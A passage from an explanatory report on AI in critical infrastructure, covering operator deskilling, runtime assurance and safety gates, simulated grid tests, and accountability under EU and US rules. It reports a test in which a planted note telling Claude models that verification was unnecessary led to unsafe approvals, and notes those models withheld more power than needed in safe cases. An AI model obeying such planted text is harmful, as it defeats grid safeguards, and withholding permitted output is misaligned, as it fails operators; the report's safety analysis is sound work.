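Research with air traffic controllers avoids the first of these weaknesses, although it has produced more observations than measurements. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of British controllers, found that they work safely even though their existing tools are not fully dependable. They learn from daily use and from colleagues where each tool tends to fail and how to work around it. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers thought aloud while watching two AI agents run a simulated sector. The display marked the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant, which let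 controllers see that one agent was too cautious about a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one when their speeds differed by only 12 knots.

So experts can work out how an agent tends to behave if the display is good and they have time to study it. These sessions did not measure whether experts would catch a dangerous mistake on a busy shift. Their knowledge may also go out of date, because a retrained model can fail in new situations. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) recommends protecting controllers' expertise and training them in the strengths and limits of AI agents. Controllers would presumably have to repeat some of that training after each major update.

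### Does using AI wear away skill?

The best measurements of deskilling come from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. The study compared examinations without AI from the three months before the software was introduced with those from the three months after.

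Before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days without AI, the rate was 22.4 percent in 648 examinations, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). On days with AI, the rate was 25.3 percent, which was still no higher than before they began using AI.

The AI may not be the cause. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, partly because Poland suspended a screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI who was not involved in the study, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the extra workload might account for the result. The patients also differed somewhat between the periods, though adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the estimate.

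A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss in polyp detection. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterward, with no significant change. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI and was 36.3 percent after the AI was removed. That final rate did not differ significantly from the starting rate once the researchers adjusted for differences among patients.

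The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish result looks more like reduced attention among doctors used to AI help than like deskilling. Even a temporary effect would be a problem in a control room, because an operator whose AI fails was using it a minute earlier and so is closer to the Polish doctors than to the Norwegian ones.

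Neither study covers operators who have not controlled a system manually for eleven months. The doctors steered the instrument and inspected the bowel themselves, with or without AI, so they practised most of their job every day. An operator who only approves recommendations practises much less of the job and might lose more skill.

### False comfort, and who can prevent it

Technology policy scholar Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do harm. People often cannot perform the required checks, yet the rules reassure the public and make it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed tool. The person overseeing the tool may also end up with the blame. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before relying on it.

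Gaube and colleagues accept much of this. They cite Green on the possibility that oversight is sometimes beyond human ability, and they warn of an illusion of control in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. They propose designing oversight with suitable interfaces, training, staffing and authority, and offer a template for recording who monitors what and how each person can intervene. They tried the template on an AI hiring system, air traffic control and two medical uses. In the hiring system, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other. These trials show that the template can expose gaps in oversight, but they don't show that filling those gaps makes oversight effective.

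Both sides want evidence, so they disagree mostly about what to assume without it. For infrastructure, Green's caution seems the better starting point, because the public suffers most of the harm if a human check turns out to be worthless. A company could run simulator exercises that mix 100 wrong recommendations with many good ones and count how many of the wrong ones operators reject in time. If they reject 60, the company should plan for them to catch no more than 60 in 100, and probably fewer on a real night shift, when nobody is expecting a test. It should keep the planted errors out of the live system. Bainbridge warns that making a computer fail more often, just to keep operators alert, would teach them to distrust it.

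Engineers control only some of what determines the score. They largely control the interface, and they can also reduce false alarms and build a good simulator. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a proposed assistant for grid operators that raises an alarm in advance when it has low confidence in its own actions, which would give operators time to reassess the state of the grid.

Operators cannot decide whether they have time to train on a simulator. Managers set the training hours, the number of people on shift and the incentives. Gaube and colleagues point out that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly, which could make even an excellent interface ineffective.

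Engineers also do not decide what operators are authorised to do. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Switching to manual at least helped the operators keep their skills, though the managers may have seen it as disobedience. Whether operators may take manual control from an AI component depends on company rules, and perhaps on the supplier's contract and the regulator.

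An engineer who assumes that two trained operators will have six minutes to respond is relying on other people to meet these conditions. If managers will not commit to them, or if no realistic number of staff could act in time, the company should stop counting the operator as a safeguard and restrict what the AI can do.

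## Bounded autonomy and fallback: what the technical design can guarantee

Bounded autonomy means letting an AI component act only within limits that it cannot change and that a separate mechanism enforces. Engineers often call these limits a safety envelope. A dangerous command then fails whether or not anyone on shift notices it. Engineers can calculate much of the protection an envelope gives, but the calculation holds only while other people maintain the conditions it assumes.

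### How runtime assurance works

Runtime assurance checks a controller while it operates, so nobody has to prove beforehand that it will always behave safely. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which the unreliable controller was a human pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn and the F-16 went into a dive. The instructor shouted over the radio, with no effect. An automatic system detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled the jet up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

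The classic version for software is the Simplex architecture, which works as follows:

1. A high-performance controller, here the AI component, proposes a command. Nobody has shown that its commands are always safe.
2. A monitor reads the state of the plant.
3. A switching rule determines whether the AI may stay in control.
4. If it may not, a simple controller that engineers have verified takes over.

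Engineers have to verify only the monitor, the switching rule and the backup, all of which can be small. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this work does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when that controller changes. This would help a grid company whose supplier retrains a model every month. But *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers must design the switching rule for each system, so an operator cannot buy one ready-made.

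A plant can be within its limits when it is already too late to keep it there. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything, but its brakes cannot stop it in time. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between allowed states, which break no limit now, and safe states, from which the controller can keep the system within its limits from then on. The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the plant within its limits. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) adds that the plant must remain recoverable even if it moves in the worst possible way throughout the delay before the backup takes effect.

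### The latest safe moment to switch

Suppose an AI component schedules pumping into a town's water tank to buy electricity when it is cheap. The tank has a floor area of 200 square metres, and its level must never exceed 6.00 metres. The pump delivers 6 cubic metres a minute, which raises the level 3 centimetres a minute if nobody is drawing water. The backup is a basic controller that closes the inlet valve when the level is high and opens it when the level is low. The valve takes four minutes to close, a monitor reads the level once a minute, and the gauge may be wrong by 5 centimetres.

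If the water reaches the trigger level just after a reading, the monitor may take another minute to notice. The valve then needs four more. Assume the worst, that the pump delivers its full flow until the valve is shut, and the water rises for five minutes. Let H be the limit, r the rate of rise, d the total delay and e the gauge error. The highest reading at which the monitor can safely switch is

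S = H − r × d − e = 600 − 3 × 5 − 5 = 580 centimetres

So the monitor must switch at 5.80 metres. If it waited for a reading of 5.95, the tank might still be within its limit, but the water could reach 6.15 before the valve closed.

This protection keeps the AI from using the top 20 centimetres of the tank, about 3 percent of its depth. Better knowledge of the plant can recover some of that space. If engineers show that the flow falls steadily as the valve closes, the water rises only 6 centimetres during those four minutes instead of 12, and the trigger can move up to 5.86 metres. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) addresses the same problem for mobile robots, where a cautious estimate of what the backup can recover from also leaves the main controller less freedom.

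The backup also has to protect the lower limit, because a water supply can't be made safe by shutting it down, as many machines can. With the inlet closed and the town drawing 6 cubic metres a minute, the water level in the tank would fall from 6 metres to the 2 metres reserved for firefighting in about two and a quarter hours.

Some safety proofs, such as the one in *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026), assume that switching to the fallback is instantaneous. An engineer who made that assumption about the tank would ignore the valve's four-minute delay, set the trigger at 5.92 metres and risk exceeding the limit by 12 centimetres. In faster systems, even the time taken by the check matters. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), on telecommunications, requires the decision, the check and its enforcement to all fit within the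 control loop's time limit. In a tank, there are minutes for these steps, whereas the last stage of the Iberian blackout took 27 seconds.

### Checking each command

Simplex removes the AI from control when it switches. A safety gate is less drastic, because it examines each command the AI proposes and passes, changes or rejects it. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which a company can replace the AI behind such a gate without redoing the safety argument. The AI must have no way to reach the equipment except through the gate, and the gate must determine the whole set of acceptable commands before the AI chooses one.

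The second requirement is easy to overlook. Suppose a gate tests commands one at a time and wrongly passes 5 percent of the unsafe ones. If the AI responds to each rejection with another unsafe proposal, and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 40 percent after ten tries (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 92 percent after 50. This can happen without malice, because many AI systems routinely retry. The tank's gate could instead announce a pumping limit of 4 cubic metres a minute for the next ten minutes.

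Guarantees can also weaken when engineers adapt a theoretical design for real equipment. *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, 2026) defines an ideal filter that always keeps the grid's frequency within limits, but this filter is impractical because it needs a central computer and a model of the grid. The paper's usable version runs on each inverter and approximates the ideal filter using local measurements. The paper also calculates how far the frequency might stray outside the limits as a result.

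### Safeguards without AI, and what the standards ask for

A float switch that cuts the pump's power at 5.90 metres would be a separate safety function. It needs no forecast and shares no software with the AI or the monitor, so it can still work when both have failed.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, covers this arrangement as one of three uses: AI inside a safety function, non-AI safety functions around equipment that AI controls, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. Existing standards for it rank inherently safe design first, protective devices second and information for users third. TR 5469 deals with protective devices. Its suggested measures include ways of detecting when to switch away from the AI,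 a supervisor that keeps the system within safe limits, and diverse backups.

TR 5469 informs developers about methods and risks but does not set acceptance criteria. It says that mature functional safety standards did not yet cover AI and that some forbade it. It also warns that a model that keeps learning departs from the behaviour that testers checked. ISO and IEC have been preparing a technical specification under the same title, TS 22440, with requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

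The companion specification, TS 8200, concerns control of the AI system itself. In Sharma and Pursiainen's summary, it emphasises that people can observe the system, that control can be handed over, that the system responds suitably to uncertainty, and that someone verifies these properties. For the tank, a test might start the handover at a random moment and measure how long the basic controller takes to start moving the valve.

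One-way data transfer is a stricter limit. The company sends copies of its OT measurements to the AI through a link that cannot carry anything back, such as an optical cable with only a transmitter at the OT end and only a receiver at the AI end. The AI can then forecast demand or plan maintenance, but it cannot open a valve through that link, even if an attacker has taken over the AI. An operator could still read a bad recommendation and enter it manually.

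### Drift, unfamiliar inputs and graceful degradation

The monitor protects the tank from overflowing, but it does not detect whether the AI is still performing well. One way to check is to compare each input with the range for which the model was validated, and to take the model off control when an input falls outside that range. A demand model tested between 5 and 30 degrees, for example, would no longer control the pumps at 38 degrees. But checking inputs separately can miss unfamiliar combinations, such as a holiday during a heatwave.

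The other check is for drift, a change in the conditions a model learned from, which slowly makes its predictions worse. A new housing estate might do this to a demand forecast. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) tracks a running average of prediction error in a telecommunications network. At each step the old average keeps a weight β, and the newest error gets the rest. If the error jumps from zero to a constant m, the average crosses an alarm threshold τ after

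t = ln(1 − τ/m) ÷ ln β

steps, rounded up. With hourly checks, β at 0.9 and a threshold of 5 percent, an error of 10 percent would raise the alarm after seven hours. An error of 6 percent would take 18 hours, and one of 4 percent would never raise it. A smaller β gives earlier warning but also more false alarms. These delays are acceptable for deciding whether the AI should keep scheduling the pumps, and far too long for preventing an overflow.

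When a check fails, the service should keep running and lose performance in steps, which engineers call graceful degradation. The tank could go from the AI's live schedule to yesterday's checked schedule, then to the basic level controller, then to staff working the valve by hand. *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026) proposes a similar fallback for mobile networks. If the language model does not respond, the network keeps using the last validated plan and logs the event for operators to review. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) sets out NIST's plan for guidance on the subject and gives the example of AI systems that degrade transparently and alert their supervisors. Without an alert, the tank could run on the basic level controller for months before anyone found out.

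A safeguard may also become unreliable when the AI it was built for changes. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers calibrated a safety margin on data from one control policy, then tested it on others trained with the filter in place. The margin covered the model's errors between 0.3 and 95 percent of the time, depending on the policy. The same team had earlier reported no violations on a standard pole-balancing task, but found violations on about 14 percent of steps when it repeated the evaluation correctly. Hobbs and colleagues' promise that engineers need not repeat their verification therefore holds for the tank, where the margin comes from the pump and the valve, but not for a margin that engineers estimated from the behavior of an earlier model.

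### What recent tests found

The recent tests in grid and process control were simulations, but they give some idea of the safeguards' drawbacks. The most informative, in Xia's *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), simulated a local grid with 26 solar installations. Exporting more solar power raises the voltage, so a gate has to approve each request to export more. Xia put 1,654 requests, all deliberately close to the voltage limit, through several gates, and in some cases fed false data into the solar installations' reports.

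| Gate | Unsafe requests approved, with false data | Safe requests refused, with correct data |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the same data as the AI | 95% | 3% |
| Same data, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Same data, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Also checks independent meters and tries part of the change first | 3% | 22% |

Stricter limits were a poor substitute for independent measurements. The best gate still refused about a fifth of the safe requests, but every safe request in the test was within 1 percent of the limit, so it would probably refuse a smaller share on an ordinary day. When the simulated attacker tailored the false data to this gate, the gate approved 20 percent of unsafe requests. When the records mistakenly listed a solar installation on the wrong phase of the grid, the gate with shared data approved 42 percent of unsafe requests and the best gate approved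 12 percent.

Xia also let three Claude models handle the requests. They usually checked the meters without being told to, but a planted note saying that verification was unnecessary led to three unsafe approvals, all of which the best gate would have blocked. The models also withheld more power than the gate did. In safe cases they released 68 to 76 percent of the requested power, compared with 96 percent for a simple script that did not verify its data but had its approvals checked by the gate.

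In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) tested a language model that set targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. Before each change, a gate ran a copy of the simulation 30 minutes ahead and blocked the change if it would break any of nine limits. In the runs where the model tended to drift from its specification, the gate cut the worst accumulated error from 11.5 to 0.77. Conventional control kept it to about 0.38 on similar disturbances, so it was a better tool for that job than the AI, even with a gate.

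Rosenthal concludes that the gate "contains; it does not recover". After blocking a proposal, it returned to the last target it had accepted, but that target had already drifted from the specification too. In one case, it rejected a proposal from the model to return to the specification. Any fallback that relies on the last accepted plan, such as yesterday's pump schedule, could have the same problem.

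The performance loss was smaller in *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026), which decides before deployment whether a learned controller is fit to run a plant. The method accepts the controller, rejects it or, when the evidence is unclear, leaves a conventional controller in charge. In simulations of papermaking and a chemical plant, it reached a definite decision for 88.6 percent of controllers, and 4.4 percent of those it deployed were unsafe, compared with 8.6 percent for the best alternative. A rate of 4.4 percent is still high for a water supply, so a company would also want a runtime monitor. The result also applies only to the mix of noise, delay and drift specified in advance.

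The weakest evidence comes from Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, a preprint that still contains placeholder text. After a line outage, a learned controller kept a small simulated grid running for 50 of 200 steps without a safety shield and 158 with one, but peak line load with the shield was still 114 percent of the limit. The shield replaced a rejected action with no action, which cannot relieve a line that is already overloaded. In Simplex terms, the system had a monitor but no adequate backup. A redesigned controller with the same kind of shield lasted all 200 steps, with peak load at 85 percent of the limit.

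### How much a strong envelope can carry

Some engineers would conclude that a strong enough envelope makes governance and human factors secondary, and there is a good case for this. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an AI trained behind a suitable safety filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind, so safety need not reduce performance in the long run. An envelope also keeps working when an operator may be too tired to respond well. The engineers' view is nearly right for the water tank, because the limit is physical, engineers can measure the delays, and the backup is a valve.

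But even the tank's guarantee holds only while people keep its assumptions true. If the utility installs a second pump of the same size, the water can rise 6 centimetres a minute and the trigger must be lowered to 5.65 metres. If nobody tells the engineer who maintains the monitor, the old trigger could let the water reach 6.15 metres, even though every part of the safeguard works as designed.

People can also choose safety limits badly. In Rosenthal's test, 534 of the gate's 590 interventions happened because the product specification sat exactly on a safety limit, so tiny, normal overshoots counted as violations. At one operating point, all 50 runs ended at the first step. Staff at a real plant would probably widen such a limit or switch the gate off. A bypass can be legitimate, for example during valve repairs, but somebody has to remember to end it, which MISO's analyst failed to do in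 2003.

Better software cannot make up for missing information. If the tank's only gauge sticks at 5.70 metres, the monitor receives the same reading whether the tank is at 5.70 or overflowing. The AI relies on the same gauge, so this is a common-cause failure for the AI and its safeguard. Wan and colleagues prove that when two states look identical but need opposite decisions, a gate's chance of allowing a dangerous command and its chance of refusing a good one must add up to at least 100 percent. A gate that allows at most 5 percent of dangerous commands in such states must therefore refuse at least 95 percent of good ones. A second gauge of a different type would solve the problem, but it would add to the cost of the system.

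The case for bounded autonomy and fallback is weakest for a power grid. Spain and its neighbours set different upper voltage limits, and no simple controller can return a grid to safe operation from every state. The last fallback may be manual operation, which works only if enough people on shift still know how to do it. An operating envelope also enforces only the limits that someone thought to set, and only while the plant still resembles the engineers' model, but resilience includes coping with disturbances that nobody planned for.

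A strong envelope relieves operators of catching rare errors within seconds, the task they do worst. But the company has to maintain the envelope's sensors, recalculate its limits after every change to the plant and control who may bypass them. If a manager wants to raise the trigger to 5.95 metres to save on electricity, the engineer who knows that the valve takes four minutes needs the authority to refuse.

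## Who is accountable: rules and responsibilities for AI in infrastructure

The engineer who refuses to raise the trigger on a water tank works for the company that owns the tank, so a company rule can settle who decides. But an AI component usually comes from outside the company. One firm trains the model, another builds it into a product and a third installs it, while a regulator oversees only the utility that uses it. Even if each does its job properly, nobody may be answerable for the result.

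### Accountability and its neighbours

Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome to someone entitled to ask and to accept the consequences. Responsibility is the duty to carry out a task. Liability is a legal obligation to pay compensation or a penalty. Compliance means meeting the rules that apply.

Responsibility, accountability and liability can fall on different people. A technician may be responsible for testing a software update, while the operations director is accountable for the voltage on the network, whoever ran the test. The supplier may be liable for part of the damage under its contract. The power may fail even if all of them have complied with every rule.

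Sharma and Pursiainen warn that autonomous systems blur responsibility among designers, operators, infrastructure owners and the systems themselves. Accountability has to stay with people and organisations, because a system cannot pay a fine or lose a licence.

### One model update, from developer to regulator

Suppose the developer updates the voltage adviser from the earlier example in March, having retrained the model to give fewer unnecessary warnings. The new version does this by waiting for more data, so its advice arrives two minutes later.

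The old version advised the control-room operator to connect a reactor when voltage reached 424 kilovolts, and the new one does so at 427. Power stations start to disconnect at 435. If voltage is rising by 1.5 kilovolts a minute, the operator now has just over five minutes to act instead of just over seven, which is too little because the job takes six.

| Party | What it knows | What it can decide | After a blackout |
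|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The new version waits longer | Whether to release it | Points to the release notes |
| Equipment vendor | The update passed on a test network | When to ship it | Points to the test and the contract |
| Integrator | How the adviser connects to the utility's data | Nothing, because its contract ended at installation | Was never asked |
| Utility's control room | Connecting a reactor takes six minutes | Whether to follow the advice | Has a late command in the log |
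| Utility's board | False alarms are down this month | Staffing and the rules for accepting updates | Answers to customers and the courts |
| Regulator | What the last twice-yearly report contained | Requirements and penalties | Learns of the update |

The danger comes from the combination of a two-minute delay and a six-minute response, but the developer knows only one of these times and the control room knows only the other. The board could have required a timing test before any update went live, but its monthly figures showed an improvement. The operator will probably be blamed first, because the operator's command is the easiest thing to find in the records. Amazon likewise blamed user error for its December 2025 outage.

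Liability could give the vendor a reason to look for the problem, but often a weak one. Suppose a test with the utility's own staff would cost €50,000 and cut the chance of a blackout from 1 in 200 to 1 in 1,000. If a blackout costs €30 million, the test prevents €120,000 of losses on average, so it is worth doing. But if the contract caps the vendor's liability at €400,000, the test saves the vendor only €1,600 on average. If the utility would bear €5 million of the loss, the test saves it €20,000. Their combined saving of €21,600 is less than the price of the test, because most of the loss falls on other people, as it did with FirstEnergy in 2003. A rule therefore has to require the test, or the utility has to insist on it for other than financial reasons.

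### What the joint guidance asks for

The most specific advice on AI in control systems is the guidance that CISA, Australia's cyber security centre (the ACSC) and seven other agencies published in December 2025. Under its four principles, utilities should understand AI and its risks, consider whether AI suits the OT task, set up governance and assurance, and build in oversight and failsafes.

Its advice on suppliers applies directly to the March update. The agencies want utilities to negotiate contracts that make vendors disclose which AI features a product contains, where the models run and who supplied them. Vendors should also tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice, and the utility should control when AI features are on or off. These terms would let the utility refuse or reverse the update. But the vendor might still not warn the utility, because the new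 version's advice is correct but late, and the vendor does not know that two minutes matter.

The guidance also states that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and such models can invent plausible but false information. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the concern about false information is weaker. The warning still seems sensible, because the planted note that misled the language models in Xia's test exploited a weakness that greater general knowledge does not obviously remove. A harder problem is that the agencies do not define a safety decision. If a language model recommends leaving a reactor disconnected and a tired operator agrees, the operator has formally made the decision, and it is unclear whether the warning applies.

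The agencies also recommend setting thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's performance or safety falls below a required level. They give no numbers, which is reasonable for guidance that covers both dams and traffic lights. A good threshold depends on staffing as well as model performance. Suppose a utility withdraws the voltage adviser whenever its average forecast error exceeds 4 kilovolts, and manual control needs two people. This may be safe on a two-person shift. With only one person on duty, it would remove a poor forecast but leave too few people for manual control. The utility would have to roster a second person, or arrange for one to arrive quickly, before relying on that threshold.

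The guidance comes close to this kind of shared analysis in its hypothetical example of AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The example's requirements cover both the data network and the people who receive the alarms. Data collection must not use more than 80 percent of the network's bandwidth, while false alarms only have to be "rare". A vendor can test the bandwidth limit, but no one can test the false alarm requirement until someone measures how many alarms the maintenance crew can check.

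The list of key people for AI governance has a similar imbalance. It includes senior leaders, technical experts in OT, IT and AI, and cybersecurity teams, but not trainers or human-factors specialists, although the guidance elsewhere recommends preserving manual skills and holding regular reviews with operators. All of the guidance is voluntary, so a utility can follow the sections its engineers prefer and skip the rest.

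### Which systems count as high-risk in Europe

The EU AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two types of high-risk system: AI in regulated products that need outside assessment, and AI for certain listed uses, including critical infrastructure.

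McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, sets out three conditions for the infrastructure route. The system must be intended as a safety component. It must help to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or a supply network for electricity, heating, gas or water. And the government must have designated the company using it as a critical entity. The draft's examples show where the line falls:

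| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies in order to monitor grid stability | Forecasting demand, where core safety functions are separate |
| Road traffic | Monitoring traffic and adjusting the lights | Analysing traffic flow without directly changing anything |
| Water and gas | Sensing pressure in a water system | Predicting pipeline maintenance, where independent safety systems remain |
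| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicting network load |

Two of the exclusions depend on separate safeguards. They reward sound design, because a utility that keeps its protective systems independent can avoid the high-risk duties for its forecasting model. But if the model and the protective system use data from the same sensor, a fault in that sensor can cause both to fail, and the utility is exempt from the duties that might have exposed this common-cause failure.

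The draft guidelines came out seven weeks before the EU amended the definition they interpret. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as optimising performance or improving efficiency is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A demand forecast sold as an efficiency tool could arguably count as a safety component once a utility can no longer balance supply without it. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the guidelines will not be binding even when final, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions.

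Under the third condition, the same model can be high-risk at one water company but not at another if only the first is a designated critical entity. According to McCann FitzGerald, the designated company does not have to tell the AI provider about its status and can instead ask for high-risk compliance in its tender documents. This protects sensitive information, but the provider then depends on a procurement officer to learn that the strictest duties apply.

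### Duties along the supply chain

Under the AI Act, the provider is the company that puts an AI system on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it professionally. In the March example, the equipment vendor is the provider and the utility is the deployer. The Act covers providers wherever they are based, so a vendor cannot avoid it by selling from abroad (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

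Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test for accuracy and robustness, keep technical documentation, design the systems so that people can oversee them, and monitor them after sale. For infrastructure uses on the list, providers assess their own conformity without involving an outside body. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and tell the provider if they find a risk. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

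Together these duties cover technical architecture, governance and human factors in one law, but they leave a gap between the vendor and the utility. The vendor must consider the training it can expect users to have and the setting it presumes they work in, and the utility must supply suitable people. Before a new version goes live, neither has to measure how long the actual night shift takes to respond when using it. If operators find that the advice arrives too late, the utility must report it, but they may only find this out during a real voltage rise.

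The 2026 amendments do more to regulate relationships further up the supply chain. A provider and the firm that supplies its AI model must specify in writing what information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. The rule exempts free, open-source components unless they are general-purpose AI models. If an integrator or utility becomes the new provider by substantially changing a system, the original provider must hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. Firms that break these duties can now face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

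However, under the amendment, an original provider owes no such help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. If a forecasting company put this restriction in its standard terms, a utility that used the forecasts to control voltage would take on a provider's duties with no right to the information it needed to perform them. The utility should therefore read the terms before using the forecasts this way.

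The March update needs a new assessment if it is a substantial modification, broadly a change that the provider did not plan for in its first assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. A vendor that described its monthly retraining in advance may not need a new assessment. This avoids wastefully repeating all the paperwork every month, but a small planned change can still cross a limit that only the control room staff know about.

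The amendments also delayed the high-risk duties. Those for listed uses such as infrastructure now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028. The European Union blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model, so a vendor that lawfully sells one voltage adviser in November 2027 can still sell that model in 2029 if the design stays the same. This gives vendors a reason not to change old designs, even when a safety engineer would like to improve them.

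The amendments weakened the general requirement for AI literacy among staff. Companies once had to ensure that people who use AI on their behalf had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support it, but need not guarantee any particular level. Overseers of high-risk systems must still be competent, but a utility using an AI forecast outside that category has only the weaker duty, even if the whole control room depends on the forecast.

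### NIS2 and the resilience directive

Two other European laws apply to the utility whether or not its AI is high-risk. NIS2, adopted in 2022, covers cybersecurity in sectors including energy, transport, water and digital infrastructure. Companies must handle incidents, plan for continuity, train staff and manage the security of their suppliers. They must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

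NIS2 is also the clearest of these laws on the board's role. Directors must approve the cybersecurity measures, oversee them and take training, and member states must make it possible to hold directors liable for breaches. But the March update involved no attacker and no security flaw, so directors might not be accountable for it under NIS2.

The rules under NIS2 are also more detailed for some sectors than for others. ENISA's *Implementing Guidance* (2024), a consultation draft from the EU's cybersecurity agency, covers measures for cloud, data-centre and similar digital providers in more than 150 pages, including measures for the utilities that keep a site running. A cloud company that hosts an AI adviser may therefore have more detailed European rules to follow than the grid company that acts on the AI's advice. The grid company depends more on national rules.

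The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers non-cyber disruption, from storms to sabotage. The European Union based it on the premise that a disruption that begins in one company or sector can cascade into others. Each designated company must assess its risks, adopt a resilience plan, and take technical, security and organisational measures, with training and exercises for staff. The European Commission (2026) advises that these measures should be necessary and sufficient but not excessive, and should take account of supply chains, interdependencies and cost-effectiveness.

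This directive is the European law best suited to considering technical architecture, governance and human factors together, because it requires one plan covering equipment, organisation and staff. Companies must finish their first risk assessment within nine months of being notified of their designation. A utility notified in August 2026 would have until May 2027, seven months before the AI Act's duties begin, and could include its AI systems in the assessment. However, the directive does not require the utility to examine those systems specifically. Implementation has also been slow. Agence Europe's *Critical infrastructures; Commission publishes guidelines to help Member States implement 2022 directive* reported in September 2025 that most governments had yet to implement the directive.

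### NIST's documents, mostly in draft

In the United States, much of the relevant guidance comes from NIST, which does not regulate utilities. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for comment, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which keeps the four functions. SI stands for "super intelligence", which federal agencies now use as a term for AI in general.

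The planned profile for critical infrastructure would apply that framework to utilities. It was at the concept stage in April 2026, when Sheh and Stanley invited comments and said it would help utilities state their requirements in terms that developers and suppliers could act on. The March example lacked requirements of this kind. A utility might specify that advice must arrive at least six minutes before voltage can reach 435 kilovolts, and the developer could then test every new version against that requirement. It is still unclear whether the profile will call for anything this specific.

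NIST is also revising the OT security guide by Stouffer and colleagues, and comments on the draft close on 30 November 2026. The new version puts more weight on governance and on how OT risk fits into a company's wider risk management. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces a related draft that goes further, proposing to combine information on cybersecurity, supply-chain, OT and AI risks and express those risks in financial, mission and reputational terms that executives can compare.

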